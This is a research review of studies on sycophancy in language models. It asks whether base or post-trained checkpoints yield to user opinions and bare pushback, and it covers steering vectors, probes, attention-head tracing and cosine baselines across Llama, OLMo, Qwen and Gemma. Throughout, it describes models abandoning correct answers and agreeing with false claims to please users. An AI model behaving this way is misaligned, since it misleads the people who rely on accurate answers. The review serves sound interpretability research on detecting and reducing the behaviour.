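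The reported figures for this control all come from single prompts. The pushback test ran only in the chat format, so it does not have this control.

### When the user objects

In the pushback test, the model answers the question and the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The objection contains no reason or alternative answer. Yao and colleagues count how often the model drops a correct answer. They could measure this in the base models of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in OLMo-2's, which stopped answering with a letter at the second turn.

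On MMLU, the base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of firmness, and close to none of their firmest ones. Qwen2.5's base model gave up more than 20% in the two least firm fifths of its answers. The released chat models gave up more than half of their least firm answers, with Llama-3.1's giving up nearly all of them, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. At equal firmness, every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model.

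No single stage of post-training accounts for the yielding. In the Tülu-3 lineage, the SFT model yields most and DPO reduces the yielding. In the OLMo-2 lineage, yielding increases at SFT, at DPO and again in the released model. Preference training can therefore either increase or reduce yielding.

Naming an alternative has a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the post-trained models switched to X on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Every post-trained OLMo-2 model changed all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a reply that worked as evidence should have less effect on firmer answers. Qwen2.5's chat model did show this smaller effect, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

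Llama-3.1's base model switched to the named alternative on about half of the questions, regardless of how firm it was, while Mistral's hardly ever switched when it was firm. So a base model can give up an answer in conversation when the reply contains a claim to follow, but it mostly does not respond to a bare expression of doubt.

That finding has exceptions. Yao and colleagues note that their base models yielded more on a dataset of two-option questions. They also cite Genadi and colleagues, who saw base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. And a base model that keeps its answer may just be repeating a letter already in the text, which would look like resistance even if the model hadn't weighed the objection.

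### Yielding across 741 checkpoints

A much larger survey shows that yielding to pushback can arise before post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. Its main test uses 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.

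Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same answers. The user then states an opinion, makes a bare challenge or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. They define the amount of yielding as

yielding = flip rate under pressure − flip rate after the neutral remark

The subtraction matters because models also change their verdicts without pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3-7B gave a second verdict that differed from the planted one 46% of the time after the neutral remark, so the planted verdict had almost no influence on it.

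In OLMo-3-7B, yielding rises during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining when the developers add selected data, including instructions. Yielding to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps, and yielding to bare challenges rose from −0.03 to 0.17 over the next 2,000. Both increases came before SFT, which contradicts the claim that post-training is always the source of yielding to pushback. Yao and colleagues did not test OLMo-3, and they let each model give its own first answer, so their measurements may still be right for their models.

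Part of the distinction holds. When the user's opinion came in a single prompt, with no earlier verdict, OLMo-3-7B followed it about equally before and after the start of mid-training (0.33 to 0.34). So yielding to an opinion in a prompt came first, and yielding to bare challenges came later, with data that resembled conversations. In this lineage, the type of data seems to matter more than whether it is used in pretraining or post-training. The rise in yielding to challenges may also partly reflect the model learning to keep its verdict after the neutral remark, since its flip rate after that remark fell from 0.46 to 0.22 over the same 4,000 steps.

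Other lineages developed differently. K2-Horizon-3.7B yielded to both kinds of pressure from its first available checkpoint. Apertus-8B yielded little until SFT, when its yielding to an opposing opinion rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, post-training changed yielding to an opposing opinion by a median of 0.11, upward in some and downward in others.

Huang and Cai also describe two anonymous studies under review. One has the same title and the same 13 checkpoints in five lineages as Yao and colleagues' paper, so it is evidently the same work and gives no independent support. The other, *Learning to be fooled*, tracked how a suggested answer affected OLMo-2-7B during pretraining. Huang and Cai report that the effect appears within a few billion tokens. That is about as early as the first usable sycophancy vector in OLMo-3, and it supports the claim that the response to a stated answer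 begins in pretraining.

Post-training continues to adjust that response through its final stage. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which argues that post-training tunes a mechanism from pretraining, compared DPO models with the final models after reinforcement learning.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, this last step raised susceptibility to one set of cues by 0.074 in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, 0.015 in the 13-billion model and 0.031 in the 32-billion model. These increases are small compared with the jump in flips that Gupta and colleagues saw at SFT.

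### Predicting which questions a finished model yields on

Two models can yield equally often but on different questions, so Huang and Cai also ask how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the finished model will yield on.

They first predict the finished model's yielding on each question from the way the earlier checkpoint answers without pressure. They then add the earlier checkpoint's own yielding on that question, and measure how much the prediction error falls on questions left out of the fit:

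I = 1 − (squared error with the checkpoint's yielding) / (squared error without it)

If the error falls from 200 to 30, I is 0.85. A value of 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's response to pressure does not reduce the error, and the finished model scores 1. The table gives I for the moral accounts. A sibling is another model post-trained from the same base, and the table uses whichever sibling predicts best.

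| Finished model | Type of pressure | Base | Own SFT | Own DPO | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B Instruct | Opposing opinion | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3-7B Instruct | Bare challenge | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Tülu-3-8B | Opposing opinion | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu-3-8B | Bare challenge | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Tülu-3-70B | Opposing opinion | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
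| Tülu-3-70B | Bare challenge | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The chat model's own DPO checkpoint predicts most of the pattern in its response to pressure, while the base model's response predicts very little. In the peanut account, two chat models made from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B, differed widely. An opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own chat model.

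Five OLMo-3 models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept much more of the base model's pattern. For these models, the base reached values between 0.33 and 0.94 for all kinds of pressure combined. This suggests that SFT and preference training cause most of the change in that pattern.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of two origins. If yielding to opinions came from pretraining and yielding to challenges did not, the base model should predict the first pattern clearly better than the second, but it predicts both poorly. Prediction is also poor for opinions given in a single prompt, where all but one of the base models tested reached at most 0.16. The chat model can still inherit the ladder, because the ladder is an average over questions, and that average can stay the same even if the order of the individual questions changes.

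The measure also excludes one form of inheritance, because it counts only what a checkpoint's response to pressure adds to what its unpressured answers already explain. On some routes, a pretraining checkpoint's unpressured answers alone explain 30–45% of the variation in the finished model's yielding. A base model therefore does pass on some information about which questions are vulnerable to pressure, perhaps because it is unsure of the same answers as the finished model.

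The evidence is stronger that the two behaviours are distinct in a finished model. After the same correction for unpressured answers, a model's yielding to one wording of an opinion predicts its yielding to another wording fairly well, with a median I of 0.57. The median between opinions and challenges is only 0.02. Yielding to one challenge also predicts yielding to another only weakly (0.15), so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Still, it agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that yielding to pushback depends on largely different attention heads.

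### What the view predicts about activations

If the view is right, a base model should already have the components that carry a stated opinion, but the components that respond to bare doubt should be absent or have little effect. Chen and colleagues' comparison of opinion heads in the two Llama models provides some support for the prediction about opinions.

Huang and Cai add some evidence from activations, though only for yielding to opinions. They used a base model's activations, together with its behaviour, to predict where the finished model yields. Adding the activations reduced the prediction error by a further 7% for the OLMo-3-7B models and by 17–18% for the 32-billion-parameter ones, as a share of the error when predicting from unpressured answers alone. Activations from unrelated models gave reductions of up to 3–11%, depending on the target, after Huang and Cai excluded the highest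 and lowest values. Some of the predictive information in a base model's activations is therefore about the questions themselves and is available in any capable network. The same caution applies to Gupta and colleagues' base-probe.

Huang and Cai then built hybrids that run the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of a finished one. With the first eight layers from the base model, the hybrids still reproduced part of the finished model's pattern of yielding, beyond what the base model's behaviour predicted (0.14 for OLMo-3 and 0.26 for Tülu-3). With 16 layers from the base, most of this remaining similarity disappeared, so the finished model's layers 9 to 16 seem to matter most. In the Llama-3.1 lineage, these include the layers where Chen and colleagues saw the user's opinion reach the last token, and the result fits their finding that post-training changed mainly the opinion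 heads.

For pushback, behaviour is a less reliable guide to activations. A base model that doesn't change its answer after "Are you sure?" might still represent the doubt in its activations, and post-training might only connect that representation to the answer. To show that the components are new, researchers would need to find the heads that respond to doubt in a chat model and measure the same heads in its base model. Chen and colleagues did not do this, and Huang and Cai's work on activations does not cover bare challenges.

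Two other studies come closer. Blank and others (2026), whom Huang and Cai cite, measured how often models from two training pipelines abandon an answer under pushback, and also examined activations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* combines activation tracing and steering with SycEval, a benchmark in which the user disputes an answer. It covers released stages of OLMo 3, Tülu and SmolLM3, starting with the base models, and could test the prediction if the tracing includes rebuttals in those base models. No clear result from a base model yet confirms or refutes the prediction.

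OLMo-3-7B would be a good model for testing this, because its developers published checkpoints from before and after the rise in yielding to bare challenges. If the components behind that rise are new, the heads that respond to doubt should gain their effect between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of mid-training. If they had that effect earlier, the change in behaviour must have come from elsewhere in the network.

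## Whether the studies measure the same direction

Each of the four views is based on a different contrast, so the direction one group finds in a base model may not be the one another group fails to find.

| Contrast | Used by | What a base model needs in order to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering against blunt character | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | The fluency to portray a flatterer in coherent text |
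| Agreeing against disagreeing answer letter | Panickssery and colleagues | A different internal response to a letter that matches the stated view, whether or not it would choose that letter |
| Flipped against resisted question | Gupta and colleagues | Enough flips of its own, or activations that predict the chat model's flips |
| Opinion present against absent | Chen and colleagues | Heads through which an asserted answer changes its choice |

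Only the contrast between an opinion and no opinion concerns user stance itself. In the other contrasts, both sides of the subtraction contain an opinion, so the opinion largely cancels out and the difference reflects how somebody responds to it. A base model that always kept its own answer could have a clear direction for agreeing letters but none for flips.

The presence of an opinion is also very easy to detect, because adding any sentence to a prompt changes the activations. A simple difference of means would therefore separate prompts with an opinion from prompts without one in almost any network. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring whether a head's output changes the answer. Experiments on chat models show how far apart such contrasts can lie within one network, but not how a base model arranges them.

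### Agreeing with truths and with falsehoods

Vennemeyer and colleagues built short dialogues from arithmetic problems and simple facts, in which the user makes a right or wrong claim and the reply may open with fawning praise. They counted agreement as sycophantic if the claim was wrong and genuine if it was right. To exclude cases where the model agreed because it didn't know the answer, they kept only questions that it answered confidently when the user made no claim, and got right in more than 80% of 50 samples.

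In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement have a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers, 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25. The praise direction has a cosine below 0.2 with both at every depth. On harder questions from TruthfulQA, steering with the sycophantic direction changed agreement with false claims by 2.9 to 4.5 percentage points and agreement with true claims by at most 0.2. The behaviours are less separate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model in many of the comparisons with a base model. There, steering with the sycophantic direction changed its target behaviour 6.8 times as much as the next most affected behaviour, compared with 23 times in the Qwen model.

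Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the network represents the two kinds of agreement separately. But the same results could come from one direction for agreement and another for truth, because their definition of sycophantic agreement combines agreeing with being wrong. Let a and t be perpendicular directions of length 1 for agreement and truth, and let k be the relative strength of truth. If each direction contrasts agreeing with disagreeing replies to the same sort of claim, then

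sycophantic agreement = a − k·t

genuine agreement = a + k·t

cosine = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

The cosine is 0.99 when k is 0.07, 0.6 when k is 0.5, and 0.07 when k is 0.93. The cosine may therefore fall across the layers simply because the network computes in its middle layers whether the reply is true. The steering results also fit this explanation. Steering along a − t favours replies that agree with the user and replies that are false. When the user's claim is false, a reply that agrees is also false, so both effects favour it. When the claim is true, a reply that agrees is true, so the two effects oppose each other and roughly cancel.

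Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier study that found its sycophancy heads by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions. They think such heads probably respond to truth. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means direction captured agreement in general, not just sycophantic agreement, and that the side effects of steering against it depended on the prompt's wording. The direction came from casually worded prompts, on which the model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time. On those prompts, steering reduced agreement with correct statements of hard fact by only 3%. On neutrally worded prompts, the model agreed sycophantically 5% of the time before steering, and the same steering reduced correct agreement by 30%.

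If sycophantic agreement combines these two directions, a base model might have both and still lack the tendency to agree at the expense of truth. Du and colleagues found that a truth direction transfers well between base and post-trained models, so at least one of the two directions probably comes from pretraining.

### Facts and opinions

The Llama 2 vectors came from questions of opinion, while the later work on flips and attention heads used questions with correct answers. The results seem to concern the same direction in some models but not in others.

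Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the assistant corrects a false claim or stays neutral about a strong opinion, and the user then pushes back. They labelled the assistant's second reply as giving in or holding firm, and computed one steering vector for facts and another for opinions from the activations at the end of that reply. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is +0.84 in the chat version of Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

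Probes show the same difference. In Gemma, a probe trained on facts reaches an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions, nearly as good as the 0.93 from a probe trained on opinions. In Llama, the corresponding figures are 0.61 and 0.92.

Even so, the steering vectors partly carried over in Llama. How often the model gave in on opinions varied over a range of 19 percentage points with the vector for facts and 59 points with the vector for opinions. Baez and colleagues could also reduce sycophancy further by setting the strength of the two vectors separately than by using a combined vector. On opinions, the lowest rate they reached without spoiling too many replies was 7% with separate vectors and 14% with the combined one.

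Most of the detailed comparisons between base and chat models use Llama, the family where combining evidence about opinions with evidence about facts is riskiest. An opinion direction that persists through post-training in Llama may do little to explain how the model abandons a correct answer.

### Before and after the reply

Researchers also differ in whether they read the activations before or during the model's reply. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that shows, just before the model responds to pushback, whether it will give in. They used the chat versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which abandoned a correct trivia answer for a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of exchanges.

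The researchers challenged each answer in four ways, such as expressing doubt without giving a reason or appealing to the user's expertise. They compared cases where the model changed its answer with cases where it kept its answer to the same question, so that differences in question difficulty would not affect the comparison. They tested the direction on questions they had held out entirely, because exchanges about the same question share most of their text. They had decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70. The best layer reached 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, while shuffled labels could produce up to about 0.58.

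The precautions mattered because, in an early sample of 26 flips and 26 holds, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to find it but 0.53 on held-out questions.

The same procedure detected whether the prompt contained pushback with an AUROC of 1.000 in both models. So within one network, one direction can perfectly detect an objection while another is almost useless for predicting whether the model will give in. The perfect score is easier to get than it looks, though, because the signal appears in the first layers, where a longer prompt in a different format is enough to produce it.

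This null result is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that flips can be predicted well in chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their cue for a user's opinion names an answer, which none of the four challenges does. Chen and colleagues found that these two kinds of pressure depend on largely different heads. The small models may also lack a direction that larger ones have.

The conflict with Genadi and colleagues' results is more direct, because they also studied bare doubt. Their residual-stream probe in Gemma-3-4B distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with 99.6% accuracy. One likely reason for the gap is that their labelled dialogues include the second reply, and detecting sycophancy in a reply is much easier than predicting it beforehand.

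High accuracy also didn't make the residual-stream direction useful for steering. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

| Model | No steering | Residual stream | Attention heads | Random vectors in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.7% | 44.2% | 25.0% | 42.7% |

In both models, steering the residual stream helped no more than random vectors did, while steering a small set of heads clearly helped. The method may be partly responsible, because Genadi and colleagues steered with the weights of a trained classifier, which can settle on any direction that separates the examples, including one the network hardly uses. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the residual stream successfully with differences of means, as did Baez and colleagues. Still, failing to find or move a direction in the residual stream of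 a base or chat model doesn't rule out a usable one in the heads.

The studies on each side of the dispute read activations at different points. The main evidence for inheritance comes from text that already contains a response, either an answer letter or a passage about Alex, while the evidence for a larger role for post-training comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. Pretraining text contains many examples of people giving in, so a base model should be able to recognize one, but pretraining gives it much less reason to represent in advance that it will give in itself.

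### Skeptics and answer letters

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) compares a character contrast with the answer-letter contrast within each of two models, Gemma 2 27B Instruct and Qwen 3 32B. The character contrast uses vectors that another group had released for many roles, each the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its default assistant. That group did not extract them with sycophancy in mind. The paper compares three of these vectors, for a Skeptic, a Judge and a Devil's Advocate, with a CAA vector from about 2,000 pairs of answers.

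In each philosophy question, the user stated a view, and the measure was how far the log-probability of the agreeing answer exceeded that of the other answer. Each question appeared with its options in both orders because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. On average, the three role vectors reduced this gap 68% as much as CAA did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Yet no role vector had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with the CAA vector.

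The Gemma result is more trustworthy than the Qwen result. Random vectors of the same strength lowered Gemma's lead by 0.15 on average, while the roles lowered it by 0.52 to 0.71. Random vectors lowered Qwen's lead by 0.76, and their effects varied widely, so some of the 1.70 to 2.27 drop from the roles may come from general disturbance to the model.

Kelkar and colleagues warn that a low cosine doesn't prove that two vectors work through separate mechanisms, since a small shared component can have a large effect. In Gemma, the signs of the cosines make that explanation unlikely. The CAA vector points towards sycophancy, and its cosines with the three role vectors are zero or slightly positive. The component that a push towards the Skeptic shares with CAA should leave sycophancy unchanged or raise it, but sycophancy fell. The drop must therefore come mostly from the part of the role vector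 that lies outside the CAA direction.

The character's name is also a poor guide to the effect of steering. Steering Gemma towards a Peacekeeper, a Pacifist or a Collaborator changed the lead by only 0.03 on average. Gemma evidently represents an agreeable personality differently from agreement with what the user has just said, which is a reason not to treat a persona vector as a measurement of user stance. Kelkar and colleagues did not test a persona vector for sycophancy, so it is still unknown how close that vector is to the CAA direction.

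### What a cosine is worth

Many of these comparisons rest on cosines, and the obvious way to judge one is against two random vectors. In a vector of length 1 with d entries, a typical entry has a size of about 1/√d. Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry gives d products, each with a size of about 1/d and a random sign. Random signs mostly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms:

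typical cosine ≈ √d × (1/d) = 1/√d

The cosine between two random vectors typically has a size of about 0.5 with 4 entries, 0.016 with the 4,096 entries of one Llama layer, and 0.003 with all 32 layers joined together, as in Gupta and colleagues' vectors. Gupta and colleagues found average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10 between the vectors of most base models and those of their chat versions, which are small but 14 to 36 times the typical chance value.

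This comparison is too lenient, because real activations don't spread evenly over their dimensions. In Gemma-3-12B, Baez and colleagues found one axis that accounted for 46.6% of the variance, while the axis that best separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies accounted for 0.1%. If two otherwise random vectors each have 46.6% of their variance along the same axis, their cosine will typically be about 0.3 in absolute value, because both will usually have a large component along that axis. That is about twenty times the simple estimate for a single layer, and it would occur even if neither vector were related to sycophancy.

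A base model and its chat model probably share axes of this kind, because the chat model started from the base model's weights. Incidental differences between the prompts can also make the two directions more similar. If the flipped questions happen to be longer or to include more chemistry, both models' differences of means will reflect that.

For a better baseline, researchers could randomly relabel the same prompts as "flipped" or "resisted", compute a direction in each network, take the cosine between the directions, and repeat this many times. Gupta and colleagues' figures might or might not exceed this baseline. Because sampling noise lowers cosines, their figures are also compatible with a shared direction that is poorly estimated.

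A cosine also doesn't show which parts of the network produce or use a direction. Gupta and colleagues' directions for different misleading cues are nearly perpendicular in Llama's chat model, but *Many Biases, One Circuit* traces four kinds of cue largely to the same attention heads. Resetting eight heads to their outputs on the prompt without the cue reversed 69–92% of flips in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. Heads selected without using one of the cues still reversed 60–98% of that cue's flips in the two models tested. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore depend on largely the same heads. Similarly, early persona vectors can steer a model despite their low cosine with the final ones.

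### The disagreements that remain

The sharpest contradiction, between Moskvoretskii and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, disappears when we consider which contrast each study used. One direction concerns how a flatterer writes, and the other the questions on which a model gives in. A model could easily learn the first in pretraining and the second afterwards. Both findings are compatible with the claim that opinions and pushback have different origins.

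Prompt format also explains part of the dispute about how often base models flip. Four of the six base models in *Many Biases, One Circuit* rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, they often followed the cue. On plain-text questions that both the base and post-trained versions answered correctly, the post-trained version flipped significantly less often in four of the six families.

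Other disagreements remain even when the studies measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that when a user names an answer, the heads carrying that opinion had more than twice the effect after post-training. But *Many Biases, One Circuit* also reports that copying the base model's query and output weights for the shared heads into a chat model barely changed how often the model gave in. These weights determine what a head looks for and what it writes to the residual stream. Both results could hold if changes in other layers altered the heads' input. The shared heads are also mostly in later layers than the opinion heads, so the copying experiment may have missed where the change occurred.

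In two further disagreements, both sides are also describing the same thing. They disagree about whether the OLMo-3 chat model's own sycophancy vector contains anything that the vector inherited from the base model lacks, and about whether a model can start yielding to a user who expresses doubt without giving a reason before it has had any post-training.

### An experiment on one pair of models

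None of these studies extracts all four directions from one base model and its chat version. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses a sycophancy direction from the base checkpoint and another from the final one to score the training data of each stage. But each checkpoint's scores have their own zero point, so the scores can't be compared between the two checkpoints.

Llama-3.1-8B would be a good choice, since Chen and colleagues have already located its opinion heads before and after post-training. The experiment would start from multiple-choice questions that both versions answer correctly. Each question would appear with no user opinion, with a user opinion favouring a wrong answer, and with one favouring the right answer. Including correct opinions would help separate agreement with the user from the truth of the answer.

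Every contrast could then be built from the same questions. Adding an answer letter that agrees or disagrees with the user gives the answer-letter direction, and the models' own answers give the flip direction. Placing a description of a flattering or blunt speaker above the question gives the character direction. Reversing the options would reveal a vector that merely favours the letter A, because a vector that promotes agreement has to favour the other letter when the options are swapped. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses this control.

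Both networks would need to read every prompt in plain text and in chat format. The base model might still flip too rarely in chat format. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the flip rate of Llama's base model from 0.22 to 0.69 on questions where a chat model gives in. The same texts without speaker roles did not increase the effect of the cue. Adding the dialogue turns would make the base model flip often enough, but it would also make it behave more like an assistant, so the experiment should run with and without them.

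Four directions from each of two networks give 28 pairwise cosines. Four of these compare the same contrast across the two networks, and twelve compare different contrasts within the same network. Shuffled labels would provide the baseline, and comparing directions from separate halves of the questions would show how much noise each direction contains.

If the four matching pairs were clearly closer than the other pairs, post-training would have kept four distinct directions. If the character and letter directions matched but the flip directions did not, the inheritance view would be right about the character and letter directions, and the construction view would be right about the flip directions. If the four directions were close together in the base model but far apart in the chat model, post-training would have separated kinds of agreement that pretraining had left together, which none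 of the four views predicts.

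## What it shows when a steering vector works in both models

Applying one model's steering vector to the other avoids the problem with cosines because it tests whether the vector changes the other model's behavior. The best evidence for inheritance comes from such tests. In OLMo-3, for example, vectors from the base model raised the chat model's sycophancy about a third as much as the chat model's own vector did.

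A small calculation shows the limits of this evidence. Suppose a user's opinion makes a network produce an amount w of some direction, and each unit of that direction adds g logits to the agreeing answer. Then

natural effect of the opinion = w × g

An experimenter who adds the direction with strength α bypasses w:

effect of steering = α × g

Let g be 0.5 in both models, and let w be 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The opinion then adds 1 logit in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model, but a push of strength 4 adds 2 logits in both. The vector works equally well in both models even though the opinion has twenty times the effect in the chat model. In such a test, the source model only determines which direction the experimenter tries.

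### Rival explanations of a successful transfer

On the inheritance view, the direction had its function before post-training. Some layers of the base model produced it when one person in the text went along with another, later layers used it to generate agreeing text, and the chat model still works this way.

A steering vector might instead work in both models just because the same directions in their residual streams have similar effects on the output. A network computes each token's logit by multiplying the final residual stream by that token's output weights, and post-training usually changes weights only slightly. A vector that lies partly along the output weights for "yes" or "great" will therefore make both models write those words more often, even if neither uses it to handle opinions.

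The vector may also be very general. If it mostly encodes approval or a positive tone, it should work in almost any related model, since any network trained on human writing has to represent tone.

Steering vectors can even work across models that have no common ancestor. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) learned an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) between the hidden states of two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then used it to convert steering vectors from the smaller model for use in the larger one. One converted vector changed the larger model's continuation of a passage from a new religion to dog-catchers and fleas. Neither model descends from the other, so similar training data can be enough to produce matching directions, although models with a shared ancestor don't need a map.

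### Controls that separate the explanations

Every transfer test needs a control that steers with a random vector of the same length, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes this control and also measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, which would reveal whether steering damaged the writing. But a vector that only makes the model more likely to say "yes" would pass both checks.

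Researchers can separate a shared function from shared output words by removing the part of the vector that acts directly on the words. The most thorough example concerns tool calling, in which a model answers a request by naming an external program, such as a weather service. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations at the last prompt token over a few requests for each of 15 tools. The difference between two tools' averages gave a steering direction. In eight chat models with at least 4 billion parameters, this direction switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of 210 held-out cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in at most three cases.

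Wu and colleagues then built a direction from the output weights of the tools' names. At the last layer, it worked at least as well as the steering direction, so steering there may only promote a name. In the middle layers of the three models they examined, the steering direction worked better. They also removed the parts of the steering direction that lay along any tool's output weights and restored its original length. At the middle layers where the steering direction had its greatest advantage, 92–100% of the switches remained. At the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 cases still switched. The same method therefore produces a vector that affects the choice of tool in the middle layers but promotes words at the last layer.

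A simpler control is to put the word a vector promotes into the prompt and leave out the vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve its mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It mainly made answers start with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of the prompt and used no vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

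The equivalent test for sycophancy would be to begin the reply with "You're right" and measure how much of the vector's effect this reproduces. There is some reason to expect it to reproduce a large share. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three vectors for giving in to pushback. The first uses replies from both an SFT and a DPO checkpoint, the second uses replies from the SFT checkpoint alone, and the third adds a spoken reaction to each SFT reply, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree". The third vector steered the model most effectively and kept its replies the most coherent. This may be because the spoken reactions make it clearer that the model is giving in, but the vector may also work by promoting phrases of assent, which a base model can write as easily as a chat model can.

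To distinguish a direction for agreeing with the user from one for general approval, the test should include users who hold a negative opinion. If a user says their own essay is terrible, a vector for agreement should make the model more likely to agree, while a vector for approval should make it more likely to call the essay good. Removing the output words doesn't separate the two directions, since both could act in the middle layers.

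Vectors for other traits provide a further check. In Gemma, the role vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested had about two-thirds of the effect of a vector built for sycophancy, so a change in sycophancy is weak evidence that a vector is specifically about sycophancy. If the base model's humour and sycophancy vectors raised the chat model's sycophancy equally, the transfer would show very little.

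These controls don't show whether the chat model uses the direction when nobody is steering it. To test that, researchers can subtract the base model's vector from the chat model's activations on prompts where the chat model already gives in to the user. If the chat model relies on the direction, this should restore more correct answers than subtracting a random vector.

Output words seem fairly unlikely to explain the OLMo-3 transfer, because the vectors act at a middle layer and a judge scores whole replies. General approval is a more plausible explanation, because the sycophantic passages used to extract the vectors are full of warmth and praise. The random-vector and shuffled-label controls don't rule this out, since neither control vector carries a positive tone.

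### Truthfulness transfers better than refusal

Du and colleagues found that steering vectors can fail to transfer, even between a base model and its own chat model. A sycophancy vector working in both is therefore informative.

The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each base model with an SFT model and a final chat model. The truthfulness direction was the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, such as ones placing a city in the right or wrong country. Each prompt began with two true and two false examples, so that even the base models had a clear task. The directions from the base and post-trained models had a high cosine similarity, and the truthfulness direction still worked when transferred from one model to the other.

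For refusal, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones and added Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Here the base and post-trained directions differed. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, as Kissane and others had already found, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the post-trained model.

So shared coordinates don't guarantee that a vector will transfer, but the refusal result doesn't prove that base models lack a refusal direction. A chat model that reads a harmful request is usually about to refuse it, so the contrast captures both the harmful topic and the coming refusal. A base model may represent only the topic. Its difference of means would then be a poor refusal vector even if the model had a good one that the prompts never activated. The chat model's direction works in the base model, which supports this interpretation because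 it shows that the base model can be steered towards refusal.

The same difficulty affects sycophancy, because base models that rarely give in provide few examples of it. A direction extracted from other material, such as the OLMo-3 stories about a flatterer, may fail in the chat model only because it came from different material.

Du and colleagues also compared how the models handle factual knowledge. They ran each model on a true and a false statement that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the residual stream from the true statement into the run with the false one, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far this moved the model towards "TRUE". The layers and tokens where copying had an effect were almost identical in the base and chat versions of Llama, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998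 on seven datasets. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but those copied in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones.

Two networks can store something in the same layers and at the same tokens, and one of them may still be unable to use the other's activations. Studies that only compare locations would miss this difference.

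### Vectors that work in a model that does not form them

A base model can respond to a steering vector even if it produces that vector poorly, or hardly at all, on its own. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence, which comes from instructions. It studied about 50 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital. A model can learn which task to do from worked examples or from an instruction like "Map a country to its capital city", and the researchers extracted a vector from each kind of prompt.

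To build an instruction vector, they averaged each attention head's output over prompts that contained an instruction. They then inserted each average into runs where unrelated text replaced the instruction, and selected the 20 heads whose averages most increased the probability of the right answer. The vector is the sum of those 20 averages. They added it about a third of the way through the network while the model answered a question with no instruction. In the best models, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

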